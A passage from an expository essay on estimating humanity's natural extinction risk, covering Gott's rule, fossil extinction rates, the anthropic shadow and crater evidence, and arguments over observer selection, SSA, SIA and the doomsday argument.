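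Caves also identifies the prior that would make the rule valid for a single case. The probability of a total lifetime D has to be proportional to 1/D². A uniform prior over μ produces exactly this distribution of lifetimes, so his condition amounts to the same assumption as the derivation above. He thinks it reasonable only when nothing is known about how long such things usually last. Gott himself defended a different prior, proportional to 1/D, and got the remaining factor of 1/D from the idea that the observer arrives at a random moment. Caves rejects that step, because someone who knows when a thing began and sees that it still exists has learned only that D is at least t. (The doomsday argument, which counts people instead of years, also depends on whether observers may treat themselves as random samples.)

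Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend a more modest version of the rule. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two of them, one that has been erupting for minutes and one that has been erupting for years. The visitor should expect the older one to continue for longer, because it would be surprising to see it stop just then. They also think Caves is unfair to Gott, who wrote that evidence about how long similar things last should take priority over his rule. They seem right about what Gott wrote in 1993, though he went on to apply the rule to his own lifespan, for which there is plenty of such evidence.

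In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, Pisaturo (2009) calls Gott's arguments "flawed and contradictory", but accepts that the formula is plausible and notes that it is equivalent to Laplace's rule. Much of what Monton and Kierland had defended three years earlier therefore still holds, since under the formula a greater age still means a longer expected future. Pisaturo's own alternative builds on work by the statisticians Bruce Hill and Frank Coolen, whose method needs no prior. It assumes that the order of past and future observations carries no information, and it can give a range of probabilities when the evidence does not determine a single one. After an unbroken run of t years, the chance of surviving Y more lies anywhere between t/(t + Y) and 1. Gott's figure is the pessimistic end of this range, so humanity's 200,000-year record alone supports at most a 0.05% chance of natural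 extinction in the next century.

Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, raise a different objection, that Gott assumes without justification that humanity will not last forever. The uniform prior builds in the same assumption, because it gives no probability to an extinction rate of exactly zero. This hardly matters for natural extinction, since the ageing Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. Adding a small chance of lasting forever to the prior would also change the rule's predictions for the next few thousand years very little.

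### How long other species last

The most serious objection to using Gott's rule for humanity is that better evidence exists. Monton and Kierland quote the philosopher Elliott Sober as saying that biologists without data on a species should "go out and get some", and they reply that a prediction can be useful in the meantime. But palaeontologists already have plenty of data on how long species last. These data also have an advantage over humanity's own record, because the extinction of another mammal species would not have stopped humans from existing to study it.

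Palaeontologists usually express extinction rates per million species-years, where a species-year is one species existing for one year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare their limits with several such estimates. The highest for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. Another fossil estimate is 0.4. Estimates from DNA-based family trees are as low as 0.023 for mammals in general and range from 0.219 to 0.359 for primates, though other researchers have criticised the method.

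Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, seem to have died out faster than most mammals. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years according to the known fossils, or 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. In the constant-rate model, half of all species die out within ln(2)/μ years, so these medians correspond to extinction rates (μ) of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million per year.

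All these rates are well below the limit of 1 in 87,000. Humans would need some special weakness to have a much higher natural extinction rate than other mammals. Large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with a higher extinction risk, but humans have a huge population, a varied diet and a range that covers most of the planet's land, all of which lower the risk. The hominin figures may overstate the danger, because *Homo sapiens* and its ancestors probably drove some of the other species to extinction, and no other human species is left to do the same to us.

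Mammal extinction rates agree less closely with the limit of 1 in 870,000, which comes from the 2-million-year record of the genus. The highest mammal rate is about one and a half times that limit and would give a 2-million-year record a relative likelihood of about 0.03. Either that rate is too high for humans or the survival of a whole genus is a poor measure of the risk to one species, and the longer record isn't enough to tell which.

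Mass extinctions provide a weaker check. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years. Including smaller ones, there have been 18, or about one every 30 million years. A much higher frequency would have cast doubt on the limits. But most extinctions happen outside these events, so we can infer little about the total rate from the rarity of mass extinctions.

Of the individual hazards Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examine, only supereruptions come close to the limits. The newer estimate of one every 17,000 years is slightly below their limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, although they write that it exceeds it. The estimate does exceed 1 in 87,000 a year, but the extinction rate from supereruptions would still be below that limit if fewer than about one in five caused extinction.

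The fossil evidence makes a better starting point than a uniform prior. Suppose it justifies an expected extinction rate of 1 in a million per year for a species like ours, with as much uncertainty as a uniform prior would leave after a million years of survival. Humanity's own 200,000 years would then lower the expected rate only to 1 in 1.2 million, because a species with a rate of 1 in a million has an 82% chance of lasting that long anyway. The chance of natural extinction in the next century is then about 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 2,000 under Gott's rule. Most of that difference comes from the evidence of other species' lifespans. Humanity's record mainly makes it very hard to believe that *Homo sapiens* is far more fragile than other species.

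## How the need for survivors could hide past dangers

The selection objection applies both to lists of catastrophes and to the length of humanity's survival. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) also raise it against treating the nearly 4 billion years of life on Earth as evidence that planet-destroying events are extremely rare.

If the objection is right, the distortion is greatest for the worst events, because the deadlier a kind of event is, the fewer examples survivors will find in their past.

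### The single-event model

The astronomer Milan Ćirković quantified this idea in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Later work built on that paper, and the best-known version, *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), models a single catastrophe that may have happened during some past period. P is the probability that it happened, and Q is the probability that humanity's line survives if it does, so its lethality is 1 − Q. The model assumes that observers exist today unless the catastrophe prevented it.

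1. The probability that the catastrophe happens and observers still exist today is PQ.
2. The probability that it doesn't happen, in which case observers certainly exist, is 1 − P.
3. The total probability that observers exist is therefore 1 − P + PQ.
4. By Bayes's rule, the probability that observers have the catastrophe in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This last probability is never higher than P, and it is lower whenever the catastrophe is uncertain and has some chance of being fatal. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio between the two the overconfidence parameter, η:

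η = P / [PQ / (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

"Anthropic Shadow" gives the example of an eruption like Toba's that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. On 200 planets like Earth, the eruption would happen on 100, and observers would survive on 10 of those. Observers would also exist on the 100 planets that had no eruption. So only 10 of the 110 planets with observers, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high, so the ratio η is 5.5.

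| Chance of survival, Q | η if P = 0.5 | η if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99 |

For rare events, η is close to 1/Q, so an event that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving could be about a hundred times as common as it appears in survivors' histories. When survival is likely, the effect almost disappears. The example's 10% chance of survival is almost certainly far too low for the real Toba, which seems to have done little harm in Africa. If Q was 0.99, η is about 1.005.

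As Q approaches 0, the top of the fraction approaches 1 − P and the bottom approaches 0, so η grows without limit. If nobody can survive the catastrophe and it strikes half of the 200 planets, observers exist only on the other 100, and none of those planets has the catastrophe in its past. If it strikes 99% of the planets, observers exist on only two, and neither has the catastrophe in its past. Observers therefore find no such catastrophe in their planet's history, whatever P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust an estimate based on history for an event that would certainly end humanity. Their main example is vacuum decay, which they use to criticise a well-known argument for the safety of particle accelerators.

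### A series of catastrophes

Real hazards can strike more than once, so the 2010 paper also divides the past into N periods. In each period a catastrophe happens with probability α, and each catastrophe has lethality β. The probability that observers exist and have exactly k catastrophes in their past is:

P(k catastrophes and observers) = C(N, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k periods had a catastrophe. The next two factors give the probability that catastrophes happened in those periods and no others, and the last gives the probability of surviving all k catastrophes.

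With α at 0.5 and β at 0.9, each period works like the eruption example. Over 20 periods, planets average 10 catastrophes, but those that still have observers average fewer than two. The chance of surviving all 20 periods is 0.55²⁰, or about 1 in 156,000, so a large distortion over a long record requires a very unlikely run of survival. Such a distortion is still possible, because only planets that survived have observers to examine the record.

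The single-event model takes P as known and asks what survivors would find in their past, but real survivors must infer the probability from their past. When Ćirković and colleagues do this for a series of catastrophes, they start from a uniform prior over both α and β. Their formula then gives an expected lethality of 1/(k + 2), the same as the rule of succession. The expected value of α is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is the same estimate someone would get by counting catastrophes and ignoring selection. This result is awkward for a paper about selection bias, and philosophers dispute whether survivors should correct their estimates at all.

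Selection can also make the past look more dangerous than normal. Ćirković pointed out in 2007 that humans might not exist if the Chicxulub asteroid had been much smaller, because the dinosaurs might not have died out. A much larger one could have killed humanity's ancestors too. If intelligent life tends to need a few mass extinctions to evolve, observers will find some in their past even if most planets have fewer.

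### Which hazards the shadow could affect

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the anthropic shadow can lower estimates of a hazard's frequency only under three conditions. The hazard must have been capable of destroying our species or its ancestors, its true frequency must be uncertain enough for the historical record to make a difference, and estimates of that frequency must come largely from evidence on Earth. They think asteroid and comet impacts, supereruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares all meet these conditions to some degree.

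The third condition suggests a way around this problem. Any asteroid that will hit Earth in the next century is already orbiting the Sun, and astronomers can look for it. Telescope surveys count objects that could hit Earth in the future, so they avoid the bias in crater counts, which can only record a history of impacts that observers survived. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that surveys now matter more than craters for estimating the danger, although the footnote leaves open a faint possibility that a population of large, dark objects has gone almost unnoticed.

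Evidence from beyond Earth helps with other hazards too. Astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies, where explosions do not threaten anyone on Earth. They can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing black hole from what they know about the Sun's neighbourhood. The frequency of supereruptions is harder to estimate, because most of the evidence comes from deposits on Earth. But the shadow also depends on how deadly a hazard is, and if even Toba was not very deadly, there is little reason to think that many similar eruptions are missing from the record.

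### The evidence from craters

As a possible illustration of the shadow, the 2010 paper plots the size of known craters on Earth against their age. The plot shows almost no large, recent craters, and Chicxulub is the only clear outlier. The reasoning is that life has had less time to recover from more recent catastrophes, so the largest impact that observers could find in their past gets smaller towards the present. For example, nobody could ever find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth within the last million years.

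But that corner would probably be empty even without selection. If impacts of a certain size happen once every 100 million years, the chance of finding one in the last million years is only about 1%.

In the online discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, one commenter re-plotted craters from the same database and found less sign of a shadow than in the original diagram. The new plot had a crater in the supposedly empty corner. It showed a mild downward trend in crater size since Chicxulub, mostly because of the three largest craters, and no visible trend in the last 3 million years. The commenter had to correct several errors, including one that dated a crater to 17 trillion years ago. An earlier version of the plot used a logarithmic time axis, which another commenter pointed out would produce a downward slope even if impacts were random. This was an informal check by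 anonymous users, but it shows how much the apparent pattern depends on a few craters and on how one plots them.

The Moon offers a better test. An impact there doesn't kill anyone on Earth, so observers can find lunar craters of any size and age. Ćirković and colleagues considered this in 2010 but thought it impractical. Nobody could precisely date a large set of lunar craters, and most of the big ones came from an unusually heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago. (Whether that bombardment was a sudden spike or part of a smooth decline was still an open question in the review *Cataclysm no more* (2017).)

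Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019), in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, avoided both problems. Large impacts on the Moon throw out boulders, which stay warm during the lunar night and break down over about a billion years. The team used night-time temperatures to estimate how rocky the ground was around 111 lunar craters, and from that estimated the craters' ages. They compared these craters with 38 on Earth that were at least 20 kilometres wide.

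If selection had removed many large, recent impacts from Earth's history, Earth should have fewer large, young craters than we would expect from the lunar record. Mazrouei and her colleagues found no such shortage. The sizes and ages of craters were distributed very similarly on both bodies, and both records suggested that impacts became about 2.6 times as frequent around 290 million years ago.

Other researchers doubt that the rate of impacts increased. Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann (2019), in *Comment on "Earth and Moon impact flux increased"*, argue that erosion can explain the apparent rise on Earth and that the dating method may have produced the apparent rise on the Moon. Lagain, Kreslavsky and colleagues (2021), in *Has the impact flux of small and large asteroids varied through time*, studied 521 large craters on Mars and concluded that the rate has most likely been constant for 600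 million years. They also attribute the Moon's apparent rise to uncertain dating. Neither a constant rate nor a rising one suggests that Earth's recent past was unusually quiet.

Ordinary loss of evidence is a much bigger problem for Earth's record. Geologists have confirmed only about 200 craters, and almost none of the large ones are more than 650 million years old. Mazrouei and her colleagues suggest that ice sheets covering much of the planet scraped older craters away. In *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets*, Bottke, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2026) trace a group of lunar craters about 800 million years old to the break-up of an asteroid at least 100 kilometres across. Earth typically gets about 20 impacts for every one of similar size on the Moon, so the seven lunar craters closest to that age imply around 140 on Earth. Life survived the bombardment,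 but hardly any craters that old remain here, possibly because the ice erased them.

The Moon is not a perfect check, because the same asteroids strike both it and Earth. Selection could favour observers who live after a long period with few asteroids in dangerous orbits, and the recent lunar record would then look quiet too. Such periods may have happened. Xie and Li (2026), in *A possible impact lull in the middle of the Eratosthenian period*, compared two lunar lava plains sampled by Chinese missions, one 2.0 billion years old and the other 2.8 billion. At a constant impact rate, the older plain would have about 40% more craters per unit area, but it had no more than the younger one. They infer that there were few impacts between those dates, unless the younger lava is about 30% weaker and so has larger craters. Any such lull ended long before humans evolved. Impacts may also have become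 more frequent since 290 million years ago, which would be the opposite of the quiet period that selection would favour.

The crater evidence is also weakest for the impacts that matter most. An asteroid about 1 kilometre across can make a 20-kilometre crater, but an impact of that size might not threaten humanity, so it probably would not cast much of a shadow. Impacts as large as Chicxulub are too rare to compare between Earth and the Moon. If one hit Earth every 100 million years on average, one would hit the Moon only about every 2 billion years. The craters show no sign of a shadow, but they could not reveal one that affected only the very largest impacts. Telescope surveys are better evidence for impacts of that size, since an asteroid 10 kilometres across is much easier to find than a small one.

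### How long observers take to appear

Selection could also affect the limits on the natural extinction rate estimated from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. People have to develop language, writing and science before they can date fossils and estimate extinction rates. If developing these always takes a very long time, anyone who does the calculation will find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world is.

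Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this matters by adding a second waiting time, the time a species takes to become able to study its own record. They then recalculate the relative likelihood of each extinction rate, counting only histories in which the species reaches that point before dying out. They try four models of the wait:

- A single chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible, is equally likely to happen in any year.
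- A single chance event becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Several chance events have to happen one after another.
- The wait is always the same length.

In the simplest model, with one event that is equally likely every year, selection has surprisingly little effect. If observers appear quickly, the relative likelihood of an extinction rate μ after t years is the original e^(−μt). If the event is so unlikely that it would normally take billions of years, the relative likelihood becomes (1 + μt)e^(−μt). For a 200,000-year record, the limits change like this:

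| Average wait for observers | Yearly limit, L = 0.1 | Yearly limit, L = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Billions of years | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

Even in the last row, the limits have changed by less than a factor of 2. (The published table labels the middle rows with the wrong yearly rates, but its limits match these waiting times.)

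A high extinction rate leaves little time for observers to appear. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years and observers typically take a million years to appear. Only about one species in a thousand would produce observers before dying out. Those that did would do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would have only a short record to study. A record of 200,000 years is therefore strong evidence against such a high extinction rate, even though only species that survived long enough to produce observers can study their past.

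Selection matters more if observers can appear only after several unlikely events in sequence, because they are then less likely to appear early. With two very slow steps, the limits weaken to about 1 in 38,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. With many steps, or if the chance of observers appearing rises very steeply over time, they almost never appear early, and the limits approach those for a fixed wait.

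If observers always take exactly τ years to appear, the relative likelihood of an extinction rate μ, given a record of t years, is e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after observers appear count as evidence. If τ is 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record count, and the upper limit on the annual extinction probability weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200. If τ is 200,000 years, the record provides no information about the extinction rate.

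Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors reject the idea that observers always take a fixed time to appear, because almost every biological and cultural process involves some chance. They imagine a world with an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year in which observers always take 200,000 years to appear. They put humanity's chance of lasting that long at 1 in 200 million, but the correct figure is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million, which makes their argument slightly stronger. Anyone who explains humanity's long record by such luck must also believe that the chance of science developing early was even smaller. If science had even a one-in-a-million chance of developing within 10,000 years of the first humans, most observers in such dangerous worlds would appear early and have short records.

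They also point to the uneven spread of modern human behaviour. Art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but parts of Africa have evidence of both from as early as 164,000 years ago. If some groups were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing of such changes was probably not fixed. It is less clear that science could have come equally early. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, which suggests that the climate may have prevented it everywhere until then. If science depends on farming, its timing may have been less flexible than that of art.

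The argument against a fixed wait is also much weaker for less extreme extinction rates. At a rate of 1 in 50,000 a year, humanity would have about a 2% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Selection could then explain the long record as long as science had well under a 2% chance of developing much earlier than it did, which is not obviously unreasonable. So the limit of 1 in 14,000 is fairly robust to this kind of selection, while the limit of 1 in 87,000 depends more on how observers arise. Extinction rates in other mammals are better evidence for a limit that low, since this selection does not affect them.

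## Whether survivors should correct for having survived

Ćirković and colleagues' factor of 5.5 and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' weaker limits both rest on the assumption that survivors should discount a record that only survivors could have collected. Thomas rejects that assumption in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence. If he is right, humanity's survival is evidence against frequent catastrophes, just as three safe climbs are evidence against a rope being frayed.

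### The net, the coin and the dog

Correcting for having survived seems sensible because it resembles familiar cases of biased sampling. Suppose Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns almost nothing about how many small fish the pond contains, because they would have slipped through.

Thomas then changes one detail: someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and Sarah knows it. The big holes are now good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either version, so being unable to catch one doesn't by itself make a catch uninformative. The difference is that the size of the holes now depends on the fish in the pond. In humanity's case the filter is also connected with the danger, because frequent deadly catastrophes would probably have left nobody alive to study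 the record.

To work out what survivors should conclude, Thomas starts with a coin whose bias Jacob doesn't know. Jacob flips it many times and estimates the chance of heads from the share of heads he gets. Now suppose a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads watches every flip and stays silent. Jacob has already counted the heads, so he doesn't need the dog's silence as a sign that there were few. If there were k heads, and the dog has a probability q of staying silent at each one, the chance of complete silence is qᵏ however biased the coin is, so the silence gives Jacob no further information about the coin.

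In a version of the example about volcanoes, eruptions replace heads and fatal eruptions replace barks. Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens life, and finds that Earth has had some eruptions, none of them fatal. She would have existed even if one had been fatal, so she can estimate the eruption rate by counting, as Jacob does. Jack has the same records but lives on Earth, where a fatal eruption would have prevented his existence. Thomas argues that this makes no difference. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about both planets, and then they differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Given that both exist, someone who had forgotten whether they were Jack or Jill should think the two equally likely, whatever the eruption rate. Learning that they are Jack therefore can't be evidence about the rate.

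The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) contains a similar argument, in which a catastrophe can permanently turn the sky green instead of killing everyone. People who still see a blue sky will have had fewer catastrophes than average, but they have no reason to adjust their count of catastrophes.

### One eruption in eleven periods

Thomas sums up his position in three claims:

- A: Life's long survival is evidence that potentially fatal catastrophes are rare.
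- B: Given that life has survived, the number of catastrophes in the record is evidence that the true rate is higher than the record suggests.
- C: These two effects cancel out, so the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

A small example shows how they fit together. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, as in the 2010 paper by Ćirković and colleagues. Compare an eruption rate of 1/2 per period with a rate of 1/11, which is what the record suggests. At a rate of p, a planet survives each period with probability 1 − 0.9p. Its chance of having exactly one eruption in 11 periods and surviving it is 11 × p × (1 − p)¹⁰ × 0.1. For a million planets at each rate, the results are:

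| | Rate of 1/2 | Rate of 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that survive all 11 periods | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| Survivors with exactly one eruption | 537 | 38,600 |
| Their share of all survivors | 39% | 10% |

Someone who compares only the shares in the last row will favour the higher rate by about 4 to 1, which is claim B. This is also where the factor of 5.5 comes from. Surviving planets with a rate of 1/2 have an average of one eruption per 11 periods, and 1/2 is 5.5 times 1/11.

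But the first row is evidence too. A planet is about 281 times as likely to survive at the lower rate, which is claim A. Combining the two gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11, the same as dividing 38,600 by 537. The 10% chance of surviving an eruption is the same at both rates, so it cancels out of the combined odds. Of all possible rates, 1/11 makes this record most probable, as claim C implies.

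Thomas calls using only the 4 to 1 ratio a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake if she treats a negative test as proof of health in a patient who was almost certain to have the disease before being tested. Thomas admits that he finds the position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to determine exactly. Their own formula for a series of catastrophes supports him, since it gives the same estimate as simple counting.

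He makes the same criticism of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who compared extinction rates using only histories in which observers appear. Observers are much more likely to appear when the extinction rate is low, and their method leaves that evidence out. Thomas puts it back as follows:

1. The evidence is that the species has survived for t years and that observers have appeared by now.
2. At an extinction rate of μ, the probability of surviving is e^(−μt).
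3. Given survival, the probability that observers have appeared by now depends on biology and culture. It is the same for every μ.
4. That probability therefore cancels when we compare two rates, which leaves e^(−μt), the formula without any correction.

On this reasoning, the limits for a 200,000-year record go back to 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 a year. They do so even if observers always take 200,000 years to appear, the case in which the original method found that the record was worthless. (Thomas also applies this criticism to Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate for vacuum decay.)

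### Whether one's own survival is evidence

Someone can accept this arithmetic and still defend the correction. The disagreement is over whether survivors may use the 281 to 1 ratio, given that they could not have observed anything except survival.

The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he wouldn't be wondering about it if they had hit him. Suppose there are five marksmen, and each misses by accident 1% of the time. All five would miss by accident only once in 10 billion executions. Even if the prisoner had put the chance of a plot to save him at one in a million, he should now think a plot 10,000 times as likely as an accident.

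*Against Anthropic Shadow* turns this into a choice between two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at himself, pulls the trigger and survives. If his survival were no evidence about which gun he had, he should be equally willing to use either for a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they must use the dangerous gun once.

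In the comments below the essay, Jonas Moss defended the correction, arguing that the living can only observe outcomes in which they are alive, so they should calculate with those outcomes alone. He later conceded that the guns reveal an inconsistency, and he has since withdrawn his defence. A player who follows his rule treats survival as certain when learning from the last round but not when choosing a gun for the next.

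The case for the correction is stronger if the universe contains very many planets. Some of them will then have survivors whatever the eruption rate, so the existence of survivors somewhere is no evidence about the rate. Defenders of the correction can say that people on Earth are like a sample chosen because it survived. Thomas discusses a similar case, in which a researcher seeks out ten people over 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found such people whether or not the diet worked. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be very good evidence.

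Jill's study of Earth is more like picking people when they are young, because Earth would have been her neighbour even if no one had survived there. It is less obvious which comparison fits Jack's case, and the two rules for reasoning about one's own existence can give him different answers.

### What SSA and SIA imply

The table below gives the odds in favour of the lower rate, 1/11, after one eruption in 11 periods. These odds hold if the same rate applies to every planet, each period begins with a possible eruption and the same number of people live in every period that a planet survives.

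| Rule and group | One planet | Very many planets |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 72 to 1 | 72 to 1 |
| SSA, only people in the 11th period | 72 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| SSA, everyone up to the 11th period | 72 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| SSA, everyone who ever lives | 47 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

SIA gives the same answer as Thomas in both columns, because the expected number of people who have exactly this record is 72 times as high at the lower rate. With only one planet, SSA doesn't support the correction either. Under SSA, an observer considers all the ways the planet's history could have gone and rules out those that don't match what they find. Those histories have far more of the probability at a high eruption rate than at a low one.

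In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023), Jessica Taylor works through a similar case, a simplified Cold War with made-up numbers in a universe with only one inhabited world. Humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War if the danger of nuclear extinction is high, and a 90% chance if it is low. A billion people live before the Cold War, and another billion live afterwards if humanity survives. People who find themselves living afterwards should favour low danger by 90 to 1 under both rules, although Taylor had expected SSA to support the correction. The rules start from different priors but give the same odds because every history that fits the evidence has the same total population. They give different odds only when those histories differ in population. This is why the odds in the one-planet column of the table fall to 47 to 1 when the group includes future people, since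 a safer planet will probably have more of them.

The correction succeeds in only one cell of the table, where there are very many planets and people in the 11th period reason as if drawn at random from the people in that period alone. Only the shares of 39% and 10% then matter, and they favour the higher rate by 4 to 1.

Adding earlier people to the group reverses that answer. At a rate of 1/2, most planets die early, so only about 1 in 880 of all the people who ever live do so in the 11th period. At a rate of 1/11, about 1 in 29 do. For someone who could have been any of these people, living in the 11th period therefore favours the lower rate by about 31 to 1, which outweighs the 4 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found something similar when they allowed for observers who appear early, because most observers on dangerous worlds would then have short records.

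So in a large universe, users of SSA have to decide whether they could have been earlier observers. A group narrow enough to exclude those observers is hard to justify. *Against Anthropic Shadow* raises the question of what living at the same point in history would mean for people on different planets. It could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after the first language. The toy example avoids this problem only because its periods are numbered.

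A slightly different group can also change the result completely. Suppose every planet like Earth has an inhabited neighbour like Mars that never has eruptions, and the group includes everyone in the 11th period on both. The odds go from 4 to 1 against the lower rate to about 52 to 1 in its favour. Suppose instead that the group includes only people whose records show exactly one eruption in 11 periods. They would find that record whatever the rate, so it would give them no evidence about the rate. A rule that makes geological evidence worthless is mistaken, and the group that supports the correction is only slightly broader than this one.

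The correction also depends on the rate being the same everywhere. If half the planets have a rate of 1/2 and half have a rate of 1/11, then even within the narrow group, people who find one eruption are 72 times as likely to live on a safer planet as on a more dangerous one. Eruption rates probably vary between planets because they depend on local geology. The rate of vacuum decay might not vary, since it would depend on the laws of physics, so the correction is more likely to be valid for vacuum decay than for volcanoes or asteroids.

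### Turchin's defence

*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) defends the anthropic shadow against the SIA objection that people are more likely to find themselves in safe worlds because those worlds have more observers. One of its three replies is that there may be no safe worlds to live in. A giant impact probably created the Moon, comets may have brought water to Earth, and the Chicxulub impact cleared the way for mammals. If life needs impacts, every inhabited planet has had to survive some danger from them.

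Another reply is that dangerous planets may be so common that most observers live on them anyway. Turchin imagines 10,000 planets that each have a 1% chance of surviving and 10 planets that are certain to survive. About 100 of the dangerous planets will have observers, compared with all 10 of the safe ones. He cites Toby Tyrrell's computer simulations of planetary climates as evidence that many planets stay habitable partly by luck.

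Both replies may be correct, but they don't justify a correction for survival. In Turchin's example, the odds that a planet is dangerous are 1,000 to 1 before accounting for survival and 10 to 1 after. Survival is strong evidence of safety, but the surviving planets are still probably dangerous because dangerous planets were so common to begin with. Thomas's method would give the same result. To know whether Earth is also probably dangerous despite having survived, we need evidence about how common dangerous planets are, which the anthropic shadow can't provide.

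Turchin's remaining reply is that some conditions might make a planet both more dangerous and more likely to have observers. If life can spread between stars, for example, regions where stars are close together could have many more inhabited planets and also more impacts. This is a problem for Thomas's argument, which depends on observers being equally likely to appear on a surviving planet at every rate of catastrophes. If observers were ten times as likely to appear in the more dangerous region, the odds of 72 to 1 would fall to about 7 to 1. But the odds change only if danger and observers are linked by something beyond the catastrophes already in the record. If a planet needs one eruption before intelligent life can evolve, a record with one eruption meets that condition whatever the rate, and the odds stay at 72 to 1.

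He also answers the argument from earlier observers by saying that the only observers who should count are people who understand ideas like the anthropic shadow. Very few of them lived before the 1970s, so people today could hardly have been earlier observers. This gives him the narrow group that the correction needs. But he draws its boundary at a recent change in human thought, and other recent changes would give different groups. Simpson (2016), who defends a different argument for pessimism in *Apocalypse Now?*, warns there against choosing groups by recent landmarks, because people can see only the landmarks they have already passed.

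Turchin accepts that SIA is a strong argument against extreme claims, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years. He thinks it may still allow a bias of about a factor of ten in estimates of other hazards, though elsewhere in the same paper he argues for a much larger one. He calculates that Earth would remain habitable for millions of years even if the bias were large. He worries more that human activity could set off a catastrophe that is already overdue.

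### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is another reason for pessimism that comes from SSA, and it is easy to confuse with the anthropic shadow. It applies the reasoning about birth numbers to all of humanity. About 100 billion people have been born so far, and a birth number near 100 billion is 100 times as likely if the final total is 200 billion as it is if the total is 20 trillion.

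The doomsday argument differs from the anthropic shadow because it concerns people who may be missing from the future, not catastrophes missing from the past. It explains why the odds in the table are 8 to 1 for everyone who ever lives, rather than 72 to 1. At the lower eruption rate, the average planet has about nine times as many people over its whole history, so a random draw is about nine times less likely to pick any particular person.

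Simpson uses the argument to estimate the risk to humanity. His formula for the chance of at least B more births is r/(r + B), where r is the number of births so far. This is Gott's rule with births in place of years. About 140 million people are born each year, which is 0.14% of the roughly 100 billion births so far. After allowing for uncertainty in the number of past births, Simpson puts the risk of extinction at about 0.2% a year, or 13% by 2100, though his conclusion says the yearly risk is higher than 0.2%. A yearly risk of 0.2% is more than 170 times the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural risks. The figure is high because births are now much more frequent than they were for most of human history, so each year accounts for a larger share of the expected total.

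The usual reply is that SIA cancels the doomsday argument, as it did in the example of 10 or 100 people. Simpson disagrees, and compares civilisations to urns of balls numbered from 1 upwards. Suppose ten urns hold 20 balls in total, and someone draws a ball numbered 3. If five urns hold three balls each and the other five hold one each, five of the 20 balls are numbered 3. If one urn holds 11 balls and the rest hold one each, only one ball is. Drawing a 3 therefore makes smaller groups more likely. Simpson argues that SIA favours a universe with more people, but that those people could belong to many small civilisations instead of a few large ones.

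This works only because Simpson keeps the total number of balls fixed when he changes the size of the groups. If he instead fixed the number of urns with at least three balls, the number of 3s would never change, since each of those urns has exactly one 3. SIA would then cancel the doomsday argument after all. It isn't clear why the universe should have a fixed number of people to divide among its civilisations, so his result depends on an assumption at least as doubtful as SIA.

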